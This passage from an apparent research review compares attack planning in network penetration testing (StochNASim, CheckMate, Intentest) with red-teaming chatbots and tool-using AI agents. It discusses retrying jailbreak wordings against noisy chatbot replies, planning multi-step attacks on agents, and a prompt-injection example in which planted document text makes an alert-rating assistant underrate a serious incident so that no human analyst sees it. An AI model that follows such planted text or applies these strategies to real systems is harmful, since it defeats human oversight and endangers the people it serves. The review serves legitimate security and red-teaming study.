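The exact value of d mattered little between 0.05 and 0.45. Above about 0.5, the planner wasted steps repeating actions because the model gave so little weight to earlier results. These experiments covered only one or two machines, so they don't show whether a single number is enough to describe a defender who concentrates on the most valuable parts of a large network.

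### Training on networks that change

Reinforcement learning lets a policy learn from practice instead of a hand-built model of the network, but the policy may memorise the networks it practised on. To prevent this, Simon and colleagues built StochNASim, a simulator that generates a new network of five to eight machines for every episode. The policy has to gain full control of two sensitive machines. It sees only the result of its latest action, so it needs some way to use earlier results.

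Simon and colleagues compared five versions of the same learning algorithm and tuned each one equally thoroughly.

| Version | Information about the past | Training steps until performance levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 4 million |
| Frame stacking | A fixed number of recent observations | 4 million |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | A compressed memory that the network learns to update | 4 million |
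| Transformer-XL | Earlier observations, which the network learns to weigh | 2 million |
| Summary of observations | Every fact found so far | 1 million |

The summary is a table with a cell for each property of each machine. When a scan finds a property, the cell changes from 0 to 1 and stays there for the rest of the episode. DREAM's store of facts similarly only grows. The summary suits StochNASim because its machines don't change during an episode and its scans are accurate. Simon and colleagues built into the summary the fact that old results remain true, which the recurrent and transformer versions had to learn from experience.

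The summary version also earned the highest rewards. It scanned machines before attacking them, while the transformer version skipped the scans and tried one attack after another. Both finished in a similar number of steps, probably because the simulator offers so few choices. Each machine has four possible attacks, and only one fits its operating system and service. Two scans followed by the right attack take three steps and reduce the reward by 5 points. Trying the attacks in turn takes 2.5 steps on average and reduces it by 7.5 points, ignoring the 10% of correct attacks that fail by chance. With hundreds of possible attacks per machine, skipping the scans would take far too long.

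A summary-based policy that trained on four fixed networks scored 195 on those four but failed badly on 100 new ones. A policy that trained on StochNASim's changing networks scored 167 on both sets. This fits OpenAI's experience with GPT-Red, which learned to adapt its attacks when it practised on many different targets.

Simon and colleagues warn that hand-made summaries may not work if machines shut down or firewall rules change during a test. The table would then contain outdated facts, and the update rule would not remove them.

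### Language models with a separate record

Unlike classical planners, language models can interpret a tool's free-text output and write new commands. But on long tests they tend to lose track of earlier findings and repeat themselves. Some recent systems therefore use ordinary software to keep records.

*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes CheckMate, a system that combines language model agents with a classical planner. The planner lists the useful actions whose preconditions are true. A language model picks one, and an agent carries it out. Fixed rules or a language model then translate the result into facts the planner can use. The designers can leave an action's effects unspecified until the result arrives, so the planner doesn't need to know the whole network beforehand.

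The team tested CheckMate on 120 deliberately vulnerable systems, and 88% of its attempts led to interactive access. It improved success rates by more than 20% over Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 20 tasks that both could solve, CheckMate averaged $0.68 and 7.75 minutes per task, which was 53% cheaper and 54% faster than Claude Code. These figures exclude failed attempts.

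CheckMate's advantage over Claude Code may not come entirely from its classical planner. CheckMate also had prepared commands for specialised security tools, while Claude Code often wrote its own scripts instead of using them. Testing Claude Code with the same commands but no planner would show how much the planning contributed.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Staying on the Attack Path* that CheckMate may get stuck on an unfamiliar system because it depends on predefined facts and actions. Their system, Intentest, stores verified facts as points in a graph and intended next steps as arrows between them. Each arrow must start from facts already in the graph. A language model can still propose steps that no designer anticipated, and because the graph stores its findings, it can't lose early ones when the conversation becomes too long.

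They compared Intentest with five other systems on tasks from hacking competitions. All six used the same language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and had at most 40 rounds per task. The table gives the results for three of them. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to 11 easy, 11 medium and 12 hard tasks.

| System | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentest | 100% | 90.9% | 75.0% | 88.2% |
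| VulnBot, a team of agents that share notes as plain text | 72.7% | 36.4% | 25.0% | 44.1% |
| Claude Code | 81.8% | 45.5% | 0% | 41.2% |

Intentest's lead on the hard tasks is too large to be due to chance, even though there were only 12. But Claude Code's instructions allowed it to give up, and it stopped after an average of 20.5 rounds on these tasks. It might have solved a few if it had used its full allowance.

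Wang and colleagues conclude that the graph was decisive, but they never tested Intentest without it. They removed only the part that suggests next steps based on past attacks. Without it, Intentest solved the same tasks but needed 18.3 rounds instead of 9.4 per success on hard tasks. The evidence for the graph comes from the comparison with VulnBot, which differs from Intentest in many other ways. Replacing Intentest's graph with plain-text notes would be a fairer test.

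### The two problems side by side

CheckMate, Intentest, monotonic attack graphs and the summary in StochNASim all add facts and never remove them. That works on a network that stays the same during the test, but far less stays the same in a conversation with a chatbot.

| | Network penetration test | Red-teaming a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What is hidden | The software on each machine, and often the layout of the network | The model's tendency to comply, the filters and the hidden instructions |
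| Do actions have known preconditions? | Usually | Rarely |
| Do effects persist? | Usually, until a defender reverses them | Mostly within one conversation |
| Can the tester reset the target? | Easily in a simulator, but seldom on a live network | Often, by deleting turns or starting a new conversation |
| How noisy are observations? | Scans can be vague, but repeating one usually gives the same result | The same message can draw different replies |
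| Does the defender react? | Staff may detect the attack and repair machines | Filters may become stricter, and providers may suspend accounts or update the model |
| How does the tester verify success? | A program checks for access to a machine | A judge interprets the reply, and may be wrong |

A network planner can take its hidden states from a catalogue of software versions and known weaknesses. Nobody has a similar catalogue of chatbot safeguards, but red teams could set their starting probabilities the way Sarraute and colleagues did. A team that tests the same product every month could start with last month's findings and trust each one less if the provider has probably changed that safeguard since.

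In network penetration testing, attacks have known preconditions, so a planner can rule out most of them without trying them and can work backwards from the goal. Nobody can list the conditions under which a particular wording will succeed against a chatbot, so a red team has to estimate from experience what will work, using a bandit, a surrogate model or a language model's judgment.

When effects persist, as in a network penetration test, each success shortens the remaining task, and the planner can treat that step as finished. Progress with a chatbot usually disappears when the conversation ends, and may fade sooner. The planner therefore has to evaluate the conversation as a whole, so a value function is more useful for chatbots than a list of captured machines.

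Where to search for attacks depends on whether the tester can reset the target. If the tester can easily delete a chatbot's last few turns, they can run beam search on the chatbot itself. On a live network, a failed attack may crash a machine, so it makes more sense to search in a model of the network first.

Hoffmann objects to fixed probabilities because they imply that an attack will eventually work if the tester repeats it often enough. This is false on a network but may be true of a chatbot, whose responses are noisy. A message that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and Hoffmann's rule of trying each attack only once would discard many such messages. But if a fixed filter blocks the message before the model reads it, all ten tries will fail, just as they would on a network. A tester who can't tell which is happening should repeat a promising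 message a few times and then change it.

Free-text replies also make contingent planning harder. A port is either open or closed, so a plan can have a branch for each result. A chatbot can give too many different replies for that, so the planner would have to sort them into a few groups, such as refusals, partial answers and full answers, and would lose the detail that makes a written reply informative.

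The decay factor could represent a provider that updates its product at unpredictable times. It would be less suitable for a filter that becomes stricter after each refusal, because Schwartz and colleagues assume that the rate of change doesn't depend on what the attacker does.

Finally, a network planner can usually stop as soon as a program confirms access, while a red team's planner has to save some queries to check that a success was real.

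### Where a tool-using agent fits

An AI agent that can read files, send email or change records has features of both problems. Its permissions and files are hidden from an outside tester, but they are often as stable as the software on a machine. Its actions also have preconditions that the tester can work out, such as needing permission to open a document before forwarding it. Any record the agent changes stays changed even if the tester opens a new conversation.

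Lasting effects can change which plan is best. Suppose a tester has six attempts and two routes to the same harmless change in a test account. One route has a single step that works 20% of the time, and the other has two steps that each work 50% of the time.

| Route | Chance of success in six attempts |
|---|---|
| One step | 74% |
| Two steps, if a failure sends the tester back to the start | 67% |
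| Two steps, if the first step's effect persists | 89% |

If a failure undoes earlier progress, for example by forcing the tester to start a new conversation with nothing saved, the tester should choose the single step. If the first step leaves a file or setting in place, the longer route is better. A planner that treated every attack as a separate conversation would choose the single step in both cases.

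Hidden permissions are a good reason to scan before attacking. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent has the necessary permission and, if it does, each attempt succeeds 30% of the time. After five failures, there is still a 14% chance that the agent has the permission. A single harmless request that uses the same permission might show whether the agent has it.

Network-style planning can't handle the whole task, though, because whether the agent follows an instruction is partly random. A sensible tester would plan on two levels, using an attack graph to track files, permissions and completed steps, and a separate search to find wording that gets the agent to take the next step. This resembles how Sarraute and colleagues planned a route through the network and solved a small POMDP for each machine. DREAM already chains attack steps in a similar way, but doesn't keep probabilities.

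Testers of AI systems can also use some reset and verification methods from network penetration testing. In a sandbox, they can restore files and accounts from a saved copy and use a program to check whether a record has changed.

### One discipline or two

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red-teaming is a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming. Their main reason is that attackers look for the weakest part of a system, whether that is a language model or ordinary software. They also want AI testers to adopt practices that security teams have developed over decades, including formal rules for each test and established ways to report weaknesses.

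In a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming, none of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers described scanning a system or exploiting its ordinary software. So each set of papers left out part of what a real attacker might do.

Supporters of separate disciplines reply that AI systems differ too much from other software, and that security procedures could impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Some want separate centres for reporting AI weaknesses. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge large differences. AI failures are often hard to predict or explain, and many have no known fix, whereas a small code change often fixes an ordinary software weakness. But they point out that security teams already use layers of protection to manage some flaws that nobody can fully fix.

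Their argument is convincing for products that combine models with other software, because a team that tests only one part can miss attacks that pass through both. A joint team could still use separate planners, such as an attack graph for the servers and a bandit for the chatbot.

Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, propose a change that affects the planner more directly. They would count a test as successful if an attacker could realistically cause AI behaviour that defeats the system's purpose, even without gaining access to a machine. Breaking into a machine would remain one way to do this. In their example, an attacker targets an assistant that rates security alerts, without stealing a password or altering any software. The attacker plants text in a document that the assistant later reads, and the assistant gives a serious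 incident a low rating, so no human analyst looks at it.

This definition covers attacks that a traditional test would miss, but it makes the goal harder to check. A classical planner can treat control of a particular machine as a simple fact, but a single wrong rating could be an ordinary mistake. Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore don't count every error as a penetration, and they accept that the evidence may have to be a success rate.

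A tester could submit the same serious incidents to the alert assistant with and without the planted text. If the assistant underrated the severity of one of 20 incidents without the text and eight of 20 with it, the seven additional errors would be good evidence that the attack worked. A planner for such tests would have to aim to increase the error rate and set aside enough queries to measure the increase.
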